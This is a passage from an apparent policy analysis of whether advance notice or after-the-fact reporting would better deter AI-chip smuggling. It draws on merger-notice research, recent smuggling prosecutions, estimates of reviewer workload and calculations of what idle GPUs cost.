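The company will choose the most profitable option in the table, so a wait deters only if reviewers often spot false notices and silence is also risky. A wait can even make matters worse by depriving officials of a false report that they might have used to prosecute. With the table's figures, a company that has to report only afterwards would file a false report ($5 million) rather than stay silent ($4 million). If it had to give notice and wait, it would stay silent, because filing a false notice is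 less profitable ($2.9 million).

In this example, after-the-fact reports that raised *p* from 0.1 to 0.2 would deter a false filer as much as a waiting period in which reviewers caught 71 percent of false notices. Better record matching or informants might raise *p* that much. A bill that passed the Senate in May 2026 would pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected, according to Sen. Mark Warner's office in *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). *b* can't be worked out from the 1998 computer notices, because the review stopped at most 9.1 percent of notified sales but nobody knows how many of the notified sales were bad.

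A wait is more likely to work on the first sale, where the seller is honest. The cloud company will file whether or not its buyer is a smuggler, so the smuggler can't avoid the filing unless it finds another seller. But the smuggler has less to lose at that stage. If the cloud company refunds the payment after an objection, *L* might be only $100,000 for the shell company and some rent, and *b* would have to exceed 0.98 to deter the smuggler. If officials blocked three attempts in ten and the smuggler registered a new company each time, it would need about 1.4 attempts on average to succeed. Requiring the buyer to sign the notice, and punishing a false signature, would raise *L* if officials could find the person who signed.

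### When the offender cannot pay

In principle, a heavier penalty can make up for a low chance of getting caught. The standard rule, as given by FindLaw, sets the fine at the harm divided by the probability of detection. If an act does $1,000 of harm and officials detect one case in four, the fine should be $4,000. In the smuggling example, where officials catch one offender in ten, the penalty would have to reach $100 million to cancel the profit.

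A shell company that has sold the servers and sent the money abroad can't pay a $100 million fine. If officials can recover only $1 million, the company expects to lose $100,000 and keep $9.9 million, whatever fine the law provides. Even if detection were certain, it would keep $9 million. Prison could deter the people behind the company, but only if they expect to be within prosecutors' reach.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, analysed this problem for accidents. He compared making people pay for harm after they cause it with requiring precautions beforehand. A party that only has to pay afterwards behaves as if the harm were

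(chance of a lawsuit) × (the harm or the party's assets, whichever is smaller).

A company that could do $100 million of harm, but has $1 million in assets and a one-in-two chance of being sued, will take only as much care as an expected loss of $500,000 would justify. Precautions required before it may operate don't depend on its wealth. However, the regulator in the model can't tell how dangerous each party is, so it sets one standard to suit the average, which is too strict for the safest parties and too lax for the most dangerous. A ten-day wait for every chip sale would have the same fault, because it would delay sales to genuine data-centre operators and might still be too short to expose a shell company.

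Shavell found that liability alone works best when everyone who causes harm can pay for it in full and is always sued. When the threat of liability is very weak, it is best to rely on the advance standard alone. Between these cases it is best to use both, with a lower standard than the regulator would set without liability. A large cloud company is an intermediate case, because it has assets to lose and needs future chip supplies. Penalties would have almost no effect on a shell company set up for one order.

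Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, adds two considerations: who knows more about the risk, and what each system costs to run. Neither is enough to decide between advance notice and after-the-fact reporting for chips. A seller knows the order and has dealt with the buyer, but officials may have intelligence about the delivery address that no seller could get. Officials have to review every advance notice, including those for harmless sales, but they can limit their investigation of after-the-fact reports to the ones that look suspicious.

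Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, also recommend combining the two, for a different reason. The firms in their model can pay damages but don't know how much care a court will demand after an accident. In an earlier version with the same title, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) explain that extra care helps such a firm by making an accident less costly on average and by making a court less likely to blame the firm if one happens. Depending on how uncertain the firm is, it may take too much care or too little. An advance standard can correct too little care, and again it should be lower than if the regulator relied on it alone. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on the 1990 paper, had to add what they call a mild premise to complete the proof.

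Chip sellers face this kind of uncertainty because they must decide how closely to check a buyer without knowing what a court would later treat as willful blindness. A reporting rule that listed the facts to collect would set a minimum for these checks, even if the report were due after the sale.

The theory gives only limited support for using advance notice against smugglers. In Shavell's model, nobody can start the activity without meeting the standard. But a smuggler can ship servers without filing anything, so an advance notice rule solves the problem of violators who can't pay penalties only if someone can stop a shipment that lacks a filing.

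### From midnight mergers to a 30-day wait

For a long time, merger law did not require advance notice. *A New Era of Midnight Mergers* (Barrios and Wollmann, 2022) describes how companies evaded the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 banned agreements between competitors to fix prices, so competitors merged. When the Clayton Act of 1914 banned acquisitions of competing firms, they bought each other's assets instead. Congress closed that loophole in 1950, and companies began merging quietly, which critics called "midnight mergers". By the time the government found out, the companies had shared their secrets and combined their operations.

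The agencies often had to rely on newspapers to learn of mergers. Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* quotes Senator Philip Hart's complaint in 1975 that if the *Wall Street Journal* missed a merger, the agencies might miss it too. Undoing a completed merger was also slow. Stapp's *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (2019) gives the example of El Paso Natural Gas, which bought its only potential rival in one market. The government's challenge took 17 years and seven trips to the Supreme Court.

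The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies planning a large merger to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then wait, usually for 30 days. In the example sale, a 30-day wait that began at signing would end on the day the servers leave. The agencies can end the wait early once they are satisfied. If they have doubts, they can issue a "second request" for documents and data, which usually extends the wait until 30 days after the companies supply the material. By contrast, reviewers of the 1998 computer notices could gain time only by objecting.

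If the waiting period ends without action, the companies may merge, though the agencies can still sue later. The agencies must ask a court to stop a merger. According to the FTC and Department of Justice's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report Fiscal Year 2019* (2021), the notice and the agencies' powers to seek injunctions together let them obtain effective preliminary relief.

Most mergers are too small to require notification. According to Wollmann's summary, the lowest threshold is now about $134 million, and much higher ones apply to many mergers. A longer notification form took effect in 2025, but a federal court in Texas struck it down in February 2026. Mondaq's *Denying FTC Request, Fifth Circuit Ends Stay* (2026) reports that the court found the FTC had not shown that the benefits reasonably outweighed the cost of compliance, which the FTC put at three times that of the old form. *What's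 Old Is New Again* (Greenfield, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 19 March an appeals court refused to keep the new form in force during the FTC's appeal, so companies could return to the old one. If BIS wanted a long advance notice for chips, it would do well to explain how officials would use each answer.

### What companies did when notice ended

In February 2001 Congress raised the main threshold for notice from $15 million to $50 million. The rules on which mergers were legal did not change, so an anticompetitive merger worth $30 million was still unlawful, but the companies no longer had to report it in advance. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) used this change to study deterrence.

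Wollmann compared "newly exempt" mergers, which required notice only before 2001, with "never-exempt" mergers, which were large enough to require it throughout. His *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018) gives the yearly averages for 1994 to 2000 and for 2002 to 2011.

| Yearly average | 1994–2000 | 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Newly exempt: notifications | 1,732 | 5 |
| Newly exempt: mergers | 2,128 | 1,595 |
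| Newly exempt: investigations | 160 | 12 |
| Never exempt: notifications | 1,240 | 950 |
| Never exempt: mergers | 1,536 | 1,271 |
| Never exempt: investigations | 286 | 250 |
| Mergers blocked, all sizes | 13 | 9 |

For every 100 mergers of the kind that became exempt, the agencies conducted about 7.5 investigations before the change and about 0.75 afterwards. The rate for larger mergers rose slightly, from 18.6 to 19.7 per 100. The later figure for exempt mergers is partly an estimate, because Wollmann could not see how often the FTC investigated mergers outside the notice system and so doubled the Justice Department's count. The rate would still have fallen steeply even if that estimate were far off.

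This shows that officials look at far fewer mergers when companies don't have to notify them in advance. To find out whether companies responded, Wollmann compared mergers between competitors, which are the most likely to break the law, with other mergers. He treated two companies as competitors if they had the same four-digit industry code. This comparison removes the effect of changes in the economy if they affected both kinds of merger equally. He also used larger mergers, whose notification requirement had not changed, as a second comparison.

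In one check, Wollmann looked only at mergers worth up to $150 million. Relative to other mergers, those between competitors rose by 293 a year in the newly exempt group and by 58 in the never-exempt group. He attributes the difference, 235 mergers a year, to the exemption. The total number of newly exempt mergers still fell because the late-1990s merger boom had ended, but the number between competitors fell much less than it would have without the exemption.

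His main estimate, without the size limit, is 324 extra mergers between competitors a year. He describes the results as close to this when he leaves out the largest mergers or the software industry, but these checks give 235 and 241 a year, about a quarter fewer. They imply increases of about 21 and 25 percent. All these estimates show an increase. The American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019) estimates that the extra mergers concentrated more than $50 billion of output over ten years.

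Wollmann concludes that the notice rule had worked mainly by deterrence. Competitors had held off merging because they expected the agencies to examine the deal, and after 2001 they began to merge. The small number of blocked mergers is therefore a poor measure of the rule's value. Similarly, in the smuggling model, officials who deterred everyone would have no false notices to block.

Stapp accepts that the threshold affected merger activity but disputes how much more the study can show. An industry code covers far more than the market in which two companies compete. He cites a comparison with price-fixing cases in which 16 of 19 industries were at least ten times too large, even though experts had thought all 19 were good matches for real markets. Some of the companies Wollmann counted as competitors were therefore not competing. Stapp also points out that the data can't separate harmful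 mergers from useful ones. Companies might have held back from lawful mergers because they feared a mistaken challenge or the cost of a second request. Wollmann acknowledges that his results don't establish which threshold is best.

A notice rule for chips could therefore reduce sales to a region without reducing smuggling. Cautious sellers might turn away honest buyers in Malaysia because the paperwork would draw attention. If sales fell after BIS introduced such a rule, the drop could reflect either less smuggling or fewer legitimate sales.

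Wollmann later found evidence of harm in one industry. He studied about 4,000 ownership changes at American dialysis clinics between 1996 and 2017, roughly half of which were exempt from notice. When a notified purchase would have left a local market highly concentrated, the FTC made the buyer give up clinics in up to about 90 percent of cases, but it almost never did so when a similar purchase was exempt. After exempt purchases that greatly reduced local competition, patient survival fell 2 percentage points from a base of 86 percent, and hospitalisation rose 4 points from a base of 64 percent. He estimates that requiring notice of every purchase would have produced about $2.1 billion in benefits for $10 million in agency costs, though this leaves out the companies' costs.

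Companies also have an incentive to stay just below a notification threshold. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, found about 40 percent more mergers than expected just under the filing threshold. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act forbids companies to structure a merger to avoid notice, and the CNAS draft for chips would need a similar ban to stop owners from selling servers in batches of 100.

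### Reports due after a merger

Wollmann's studies of exempt mergers compare advance notice with no notice at all. They don't test whether an after-the-fact report would have deterred the same companies, because the 2001 change did not replace the old filing with one.

Barrios and Wollmann come closer to testing this. Under American securities law, a public company that completes a purchase worth at least 10 percent of its own assets must promptly file an Item 2 report for investors, which antitrust officials can also read. Barrios and Wollmann compared purchases just above the 10 percent line with those just below it, using purchases between 2002 and 2016 that were exempt from advance notice.

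At the line, the share of purchases with an Item 2 report rose by 34 percentage points, and the share of purchases that were between competitors fell by 11 points. Some purchases above the line had no report and some below it had one, so Barrios and Wollmann divided the second change by the first (11/34 ≈ 0.32). This implies that, among purchases reported only because of the rule, the share between competitors was about 32 points lower than it would have been without a report.

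The paper then repeated the comparison for purchases large enough to require advance notice. The share with an Item 2 report again rose at the threshold where that report becomes mandatory, but the share of purchases between competitors did not fall. Officials already knew about these mergers, so a later report did not add to the antitrust risk.

This is the best evidence here that a report can deter transactions even when it is due afterward, too late for officials to stop them. But the study is a working paper that had not been peer reviewed. Some companies might also have stayed under the reporting threshold by buying a slightly smaller competitor rather than giving up on a merger. And Item 2 reports are public, so customers and rivals can complain to the agencies about what they read. BIS would probably keep chip reports confidential and would have to find the suspicious ones itself.

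The result for larger mergers suggests that a later report adds little deterrence once officials have an advance notice, but this may not hold for chips. Officials can easily find the two companies named in a merger notice again, whereas a chip notice can only state where the servers are supposed to go. Officials would still need a later report to learn whether the servers arrived.

### Prior approval for repeat offenders

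The FTC has used both prior approval and prior notice for companies that have already tried an unlawful merger. The FTC says that before 1995 it required these companies to get its approval for any later purchase in at least the same market. It then dropped the practice in most cases. Jenner & Block's *FTC Reverses Quarter-Century of Enforcement Policy* says the main exception was for companies with a history of anticompetitive mergers below the threshold for ordinary notice.

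In July 2021 the FTC voted to abandon the 1995 policy. That October, its *Statement of the Commission on Use of Prior Approval Provisions* (2021) again made prior approval a routine requirement for companies under a merger order. The requirement lasts at least ten years, according to Wollmann's *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*. PYMNTS's *Red Light, Yellow Light* (2026) reports that the FTC went on to include it in nearly 80 percent of its settlements, but that the Trump administration has so far abandoned it.

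Holly Vedova, who directed the FTC's competition bureau in 2021, said the prior approval policy would make companies think twice because "the FTC can simply say no", according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Plans to Impose Prior Approval Requirements for Future Transactions*. Under prior notice, a purchase goes ahead unless the FTC persuades a court to stop it, whereas under prior approval the company has to persuade the FTC.

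In the smuggling model, prior approval raises *b* because officials can refuse a transfer they doubt. If it raised *b* from 0.3 to 0.75, a false application would lose $250,000 on average (0.25 × 5 − 0.75 × 2 = −0.25), so a smuggler would not file one. But prior approval does not raise *q*. Smugglers who expect a refusal can ship without applying, just as they can ship without giving notice.

The FTC's approach also limits the burden on honest companies, since only those with a bad record need approval. According to PYMNTS's *Going Backwards*, a critique of the 2021 policy, the FTC justified approval clauses partly by saying they help it learn of harmful mergers too small for ordinary notice. BIS could likewise let most owners report after a transfer, but require owners that had filed a false report or lost track of servers to get approval before transferring any number of chips. A new shell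 company would have no record, so the requirement would also have to apply to the directors behind it and to the operator of the building that housed the missing servers.

### Merging companies cannot disappear

Two companies that merge still have offices, staff and customers. If they skip a required notice, competitors will probably find out about the merger, and the companies face a fine for each day of the violation. The agencies can also sue to break up the merged company, though that is slow. In the model, *q* is high and the company can pay *F*. A smuggler's shell company, by contrast, can close within weeks, and by then the servers may be in a Chinese data centre that no American official can enter.

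Reviewers also have an easier job with mergers than with chip sales. Two dialysis companies can't hide that their clinics are in the same town, and the agencies can ask patients and doctors about them. In the example chip sale, the shell company and the genuine data-centre operator look the same on paper. If officials could still spot false chip notices as reliably as the FTC acted against the most harmful dialysis purchases, *b* would be about 0.9 and the smuggler would lose $1.3 million on average by filing.

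The companies in the 2001 study also filed notice when the law required it and stopped when it didn't. Their behaviour shows how companies that file honestly respond to scrutiny, but it is poor evidence about people who would forge a filing. Wollmann found that after 2001, mergers whose price the parties did not publish rose by nearly 50 percent relative to those with a published price, and he argues that many companies were withholding prices, as the law allowed, to avoid antitrust attention.

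The evidence from mergers therefore applies best to established chip sellers. A distributor with a warehouse, a bank account and a supply agreement to protect has much the same reasons to avoid scrutiny as a merging company. If it had to name each buyer to BIS, it might refuse an order it would now accept without many questions. The Item 2 results suggest that a report due soon after the sale could have some of this effect, because the distributor would still be in business when officials read it. The shell company has less to fear from a reporting deadline before or after the sale, and would need only one seller willing to break the rules.

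## The chance to stop a transfer before the chips are out of reach

If penalties don't deter a shell company, officials have to stop the servers themselves. They must learn of the transfer, review it and act while the servers are still somewhere that they, or a government willing to help them, have power. Counted in days, the condition is

day the report arrives + days to review + days to act ≤ last day within reach.

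In the example sale, the servers leave the seller's country on day 30, which is the last day to stop them if only the seller's government will help. If the buyer's government will help too, the last day is day 40, when a shell company would send them on to China. Suppose officials need ten days to review a report and another seven to get police to the servers.

| Deadline | Report arrives | Police can reach the address by | Where the servers are by then |
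|---|---|---|---|
| 25 days before departure | Day 5 | Day 22 | In the seller's racks |
| 10 days before departure | Day 20 | Day 37 | At the buyer's address |
| 5 days after departure | Day 35 | Day 52 | Gone for 12 days |
| End of the following month | Day 58 to 91 | Day 75 to 108 | Gone for 35 to 68 days |

If the seller is honest and the rule includes a ten-day wait, officials don't need police, because the seller will keep the servers once it receives an objection. Without a wait, the seller could file as the truck was loading on day 30, and the police would not arrive until day 47. Officials could still stop this transfer with a report due five days after departure, but they would have only five days for both the review and the search.

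### Powers before and after delivery

Officials have the most options while the seller still has the servers. BIS can write to a company that a particular sale needs a licence, even if the general rules don't require one. Exporters call this an "is informed" letter. Sending one costs BIS almost nothing, and a seller that ships anyway can hardly claim it didn't know the sale needed a licence.

| Power | What it does | Use in the example sale | After delivery on day 33 |
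|---|---|---|---|
| Letter imposing a licence requirement | Makes the sale unlawful without a licence | Until day 30 | Can cover the buyer's next transfer, but a smuggler would ignore it |
| Refusal of export clearance | Keeps the cargo from leaving the country | Until day 30, by the seller's government | None over this shipment |
| Detention | Holds the cargo while officials check it | At any cooperating port | Possible if the servers reach another such port |
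| Seizure | Takes the servers from their holder | Wherever a cooperating government has legal grounds | Possible until day 40 |
| Request to a foreign government | Asks it to inspect, detain or seize | From the day officials have evidence | Possible until day 40 |
| Blacklisting on the Entity List | Requires a licence for later sales to the buyer | Blocks this sale too if BIS acts by day 30 | Continues, but does not bring back the servers |

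The servers in the example never pass through American customs, but BIS can still write to the seller, because American-made servers stay under its rules abroad. BIS depends on the two governments for anything that requires opening a crate, and both may lack a law against the sale. Officials have more control over H200-class chips bound for China, since a US laboratory has to test samples before export.

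### Three cases against four deadlines

Prosecutors have published enough detail in three smuggling cases to show roughly when each kind of report would have arrived. The departure date in the Texas case comes from news reports of the court documents. The other two departure dates are assumptions that fit the published periods, because the exact shipment dates are not public.

| | US indictment of March 2026 | Singapore fraud case | Texas case |
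|---|---|---|---|
| Departure | 1 May 2025 (assumed) | 31 December 2024 (assumed) | 25 November 2024 |
| 25 days before | 6 April | 6 December | 31 October |
| 10 days before | 21 April | 21 December | 15 November |
| 5 days after | 6 May | 5 January 2025 | 30 November |
| End of the following month | 30 June | 31 January 2025 | 31 December |
| First official action reported | Inspection, December 2025 | Raids, 26 February 2025 | Chips stopped in Atlanta, 24 February 2025 |

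In each case, even the slowest report would have reached officials before the first action in the table. But a report can prompt an investigation only if it contains something suspicious or someone notices it is missing.

### $2.5 billion of servers

The largest case concerns the American server maker Super Micro. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, at the direction of three people who worked for or with the manufacturer. Prosecutors allege the three conspired to divert the servers to China without a licence. At least $510 million of servers, about ten times the value of the example sale, allegedly went there between late April and mid-May 2025.

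The manufacturer audited the buyer in August 2025. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates the Commerce Department's inspection to December, more than six months after the $510 million of servers had allegedly left. Prosecutors filed the indictment on 17 March 2026, and the court unsealed it two days later.

One of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant had not appeared in court by then. Super Micro is not a defendant.

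A truthful notice would have listed customers in China, and BIS could have stopped the shipment under either advance deadline. A truthful report on 6 May would have helped only if the Southeast Asian company still had the servers. By 30 June, the $510 million of servers would have been gone for at least six weeks.

A false filing is more likely, and the person who submitted it might have believed it. Prosecutors say the defendants deceived the manufacturer's compliance staff, who could have named the Southeast Asian company as the end user in good faith. To find the lie, a reviewer would have had to check whether that company had room for everything it was buying. As the company's purchases grew, the compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits, but Liaw and the third defendant allegedly got the holds removed. A sales executive could not have removed a hold imposed by BIS, which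 is a good argument for advance notice even when the seller already checks its buyers. Twenty-five days would give BIS time to contact the data centre's landlord and the local government, but ten might not.

If the manufacturer had filed nothing, BIS could have compared its notices with the export filings for servers leaving the United States and seen that a notice was missing. It could not have checked the onward shipment to China this way. The register would have kept listing the servers at the Southeast Asian address until somebody visited.

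Late reports would have been more useful here than the 30 June date suggests, because the purchases went on for so long. Under the end-of-month deadline, by 31 March BIS would have had a record of every transfer through February 2025, several weeks before the alleged surge. It could have inspected the earlier purchases in April and put the buyer on the Entity List. But prosecutors allege that the defendants tried to mislead both the company's auditors and the government's inspector, so officers would have needed to test the machines as well as count them. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that, according to the indictment, Sun made false statements to a Commerce officer during the government's inspection.

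### $390 million through Singapore

Singapore police learned of a suspected diversion from an anonymous tip about servers going to Malaysia (Singapore Law Watch, *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers*). They raided several places and arrested three men on 26 February 2025, and prosecutors charged the men with fraud the next day. The charges concern false statements to server suppliers in 2023 and 2024 about who would use the machines (The Star, *Three charged with fraud that media linked to Nvidia chips*, 2025). On 13 March, prosecutors told the court that the case involved $390 million of transactions (Reuters, *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions*, 2025).

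By the time of the charges, the servers had left for Malaysia. The Star's *Singapore adds charges against men suspected of server fraud* (2025) reports that the authorities were still trying to work out where they had gone next. If the last servers left Singapore at the end of 2024, a report under any of the four deadlines would have been due at least 26 days before the raids. For servers that left in 2023, even the report with the longest deadline would have been due more than a year before the raids.

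A truthful report of the move to Malaysia would have contradicted what the men allegedly told the suppliers. Either advance notice would have let Singapore hold the servers while it investigated. If the report had come after the servers left, Singapore would have needed Malaysia's help to stop them, and Malaysia could have helped only while they were still there.

If the men had falsely reported that the servers were still in Singapore, or filed no report, the register would have shown a Singapore address. A random inspection of that address could have revealed that the servers were missing, even without the tip-off.

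The case also shows that officials abroad can act without enforcing American export rules. The Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025) describes an independent investigation under Singapore's own penal code, where the suspected offence carries up to 20 years in prison. A foreign government that won't seize servers because a buyer broke an American rule may still seize them because the buyer lied to a supplier. A notice that included the buyer's signed statement would give that government evidence it could use under its own law.

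### A dormant company in Texas

The Texas case has the clearest timeline, and the defendant pleaded guilty. Alan Hao Hsu's company had been inactive until October 2024, when it began buying Nvidia chips from a supplier in North Carolina, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. On 12 November, Hsu inspected the chips for his first sale, worth $10.8 million. They left for Singapore on 25 November and went on to Hong Kong without a licence. Three months later, on 24 February 2025, Commerce Department agents stopped 32 chips in Atlanta.

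Hsu and his company bought or tried to buy $160.8 million of chips, and prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China. Covering Katy News reports that officials stopped $160 million worth, which can't be right if $50 million worth got through. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) quotes the US attorney as saying that officials prevented about $100 million more from leaving, which fits the total much better.

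Even a false notice might have stopped the first shipment. The company had been dormant for ten years and gave a vacant office suite in the United States as its address. A reviewer could have learned this from a records search and a visit to the suite, probably within ten days. The shell company in the example sale would be harder to expose because it is abroad and has rented real space.

By 30 November, the chips might already have been in Hong Kong. A report on 31 December would have been too late to intercept them, but it would have given BIS 55 days to investigate the company before the Atlanta stop, and perhaps to prevent shipments during that time.

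If Hsu had filed nothing, the CNAS draft would not have required anyone else to report the chips. It covers only transfers that involve a foreign place or company, and the North Carolina supplier was selling to a company in Texas. A rule that also covered large domestic resales would have given BIS the supplier's account of who had the chips, but it would produce many more reports, nearly all on honest sales.

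### Chips caught before they left

A Florida indictment shows how the location of chips affects whether the government can seize them. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), four people exported 400 Nvidia A100 GPUs to China in two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025. Agents disrupted two later shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100 GPUs and one of 50 H200s. These remain allegations. The government is seeking forfeiture of the 50 H200s, but it could not enforce a forfeiture order against the 400 A100s in China.

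Companies have stopped suspicious sales too. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an order for 750 servers, worth about $170 million, that one of three defendants placed with a California hardware company in October 2023. He allegedly claimed to represent a Thai company and certified that the servers were not going to China. In January 2024 he paid more than $20 million, and the hardware company noticed during a compliance review that a Chinese business was involved. In early February, the chipmaker tried but could not verify the Thai end user, and the sale did not go through.

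That check succeeded at least three months after the order, so ten days might not have been enough. In April 2024 the same defendant allegedly tried to buy another 500 servers in the name of a different Thai company. That sale also failed, so a register of completed transfers would show neither attempt. With advance notice, BIS could have recognised the people behind the first order when they placed the second. After-the-fact reporting could provide some of this benefit if sellers also had to report orders they cancelled because they could not verify the buyer.

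Officials abroad sometimes learn where servers went only when it is too late to stop them. In a case prosecutors brought in the autumn of 2026, a California company shipped 27 servers with H100 chips from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). Soon afterwards, a co-conspirator allegedly emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China. The United States required no licence to ship them to Malaysia, so customs officers in Los Angeles had no reason to hold the cargo unless they already suspected the buyer.

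Agents arrested the owner on 1 October, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), and he has yet to stand trial. His 27 servers would not have reached the 100-item threshold in the CNAS draft, though his total sales probably would have. Prosecutors say his company received more than $176 million from two Malaysian companies in 2024. At the same price of about $281,000 a server, that would buy about 625 servers, or 156 a quarter.

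### A merger can wait for a court

Delay is also harmful in merger enforcement, but the harm builds up gradually. If a merged company raises prices, customers lose money until a court breaks it up, so an official who acts a month sooner spares them about a month of losses. The El Paso Natural Gas case took 17 years, but the pipelines were still in the United States and a court could still order the company to sell them.

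Nearly all the harm from a chip transfer depends on whether police get to the chips before they are out of reach. If police find the 128 servers on day 39, China gets none of their computing power, but by day 41 it has all of it for as long as the servers work, perhaps five years. Learning of the sale on day 60 instead of day 90 would not change what happens to these servers.

A slightly earlier deadline may therefore make no difference. In the example sale, moving the report from day 60 to day 50 would still leave it too late to stop the shipment. A government that wants to intercept the first shipment needs a report before departure or within a few days after it. Even with a five-day reporting deadline, the review would have to take much less than ten days.

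Some smugglers wait longer before they move the chips, as the Malaysian shell company did. If the buyer in the example waited until day 55, officials with a five-day report could reach the servers on day 52. But smugglers would probably move the chips sooner once they knew the deadline, so BIS should not count on this extra time.

### Twelve reviewers and a backlog

Advance notice gives officials a chance to intervene only if somebody reads it in time. Suppose chip owners file 5,000 notices a year and a reviewer spends four hours on each, looking up the buyer, its owners and the delivery address. That comes to 20,000 hours a year. A full-time employee has about 1,700 working hours a year after leave and training, so BIS would need about 12 reviewers.

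Four hours is not long enough to review a difficult buyer. If one notice in 20 took 40 hours, the total would rise to 29,000 hours, enough work for about 17 reviewers. If three other agencies each spent four hours on every notice, as several did with the computer notices of 1998, the government would need about 47 people for the simple reviews alone.

The salaries would be affordable. Assuming each reviewer costs $200,000 a year, 12 reviewers would cost $2.4 million a year, or $12 million over five years. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Chip Security Act to cost about the same amount through 2031.

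BIS's capacity for visits abroad is a tighter limit. If one notice in 20 called for a visit in East, South or Southeast Asia, each of BIS's six officers for the region would have to make about 42 visits a year, nearly one a week, on top of existing work. They would also have to reach each address before the waiting period ended.

Twelve reviewers could handle 5,000 notices a year only if nobody left and the notices came in evenly. If two resigned, the other ten could review 4,250. The remaining 750, or 15 percent, would clear without review when their waiting periods ended. If the unreviewed notices were a random sample, the chance *b* of blocking a false one would fall from 0.3 to about 0.26.

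The effect would be worse if the reviewers handled notices strictly in the order they arrived. The queue would grow until they opened each notice on its last day, too late to question the seller or call another agency. They should start with large orders from unfamiliar buyers. If they have to let some notices lapse, those should be for repeat sales to data centres that officers have already visited.

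Another 43-day government shutdown would let about 600 notices clear without review, since about 20 would arrive each working day. The rule could prevent this by pausing the waiting period during a shutdown, as License Exception NAC does.

Automatic clearance should also not protect a seller who lied. As with mergers, officials could keep the power to act after the wait, and the rule could say that a cleared notice is no defence if the filing was false. BIS could mark unreviewed notices for a check after delivery. Its six officers could not visit all 750 addresses, but they could visit a random sample, and buyers would not know in advance which ones.

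After-the-fact reports need fewer staff. If the matching program flagged one report in ten, reviewing the 500 flagged reports would take 2,000 hours a year, slightly more than one full-time job. But a five-day report on the example sale can't help intercept the chips after day 40. BIS would therefore need at least a second reviewer to cover leave and illness, and someone on call who could ask a foreign government to act the same day.

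## The cost of waiting and the exemptions that reduce it

A waiting period costs money when it keeps chips idle that would otherwise be earning rent. The cost is

chips × rental price per hour × 24 × utilisation × days of added idleness.

Utilisation is the share of hours customers would have paid for. Added idleness includes only the days the chips sit unused because of the rule. If the seller needs a week to pack and ship the servers anyway, that week isn't part of the cost.

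### A month's delay for 1,024 GPUs

Suppose the 128 servers in the example sale are in boxes in a warehouse, and a rule keeps them there for 30 days. If each GPU would have rented for $2.50 an hour, 80 percent of the time, the delay costs

1,024 × $2.50 × 24 × 0.8 × 30 ≈ $1.47 million.

At an assumed $35,000 per GPU, the hardware is worth about $35.8 million, so the lost rent is about 4 percent of its value.

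*Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, cites Silicon Data figures showing that the rent for an H100 rose from just under $2 an hour in January 2026 to close to $3 by August. Customers who rent on demand can pay much more. The cloud company Nebius raised its prices on 1 October to $4.50 for the H100 and $8.50 for the newer B200, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

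| Rent | Price per GPU-hour | Cost of 10 idle days | Cost of 30 idle days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumption | $2.50 | $0.49 million | $1.47 million |
| H100, August 2026 | $3.00 | $0.59 million | $1.77 million |
| H100, Nebius on demand | $4.50 | $0.88 million | $2.65 million |
| B200, Nebius on demand | $8.50 | $1.67 million | $5.01 million |

For 1,024 H100s, $3 is probably the most realistic price, because a customer who rents that many at once would expect a discount on the list price.

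Recent hardware prices are harder to find. *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, a September report from the Chinese price service Shanghai Metals Market (SMM), gives an offer of 3.4 million yuan for an H100 server, with a warning that one quote can't represent the market. SMM's October report, *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*, gives a quote of 84,000 yuan per server per month for renting 128 of these servers, the number in the example sale. At those prices and 80 percent utilisation, a 30-day delay costs 8.6 million yuan on hardware worth 435 million, or about 2 percent. The share is lower than before mainly because the hardware is much more expensive, perhaps because H100s are scarce in China. With rent at $3 and hardware still at $35,000, it would be 5 percent.

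Depreciation doesn't add to these figures, because the GPUs lose value whether they are running or in boxes. If 1,024 GPUs at $35,000 each lose their value evenly over six years, they lose about $490,000 in 30 days. The delay costs the owner only the $1.47 million the GPUs would have earned by running, so adding depreciation would overstate the cost by a third. Strictly, the cost is those lost earnings minus the price of the electricity that the idle machines don't use.

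The depreciation figure would have been a poor guide in 2026 even on its own. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found rents for every GPU model it tracked to be 9 to 143 percent higher than straight-line depreciation over six years would predict.

### When the wait costs nothing

If the seller files early enough, the wait adds no idle days. The number of days by which it postpones departure is

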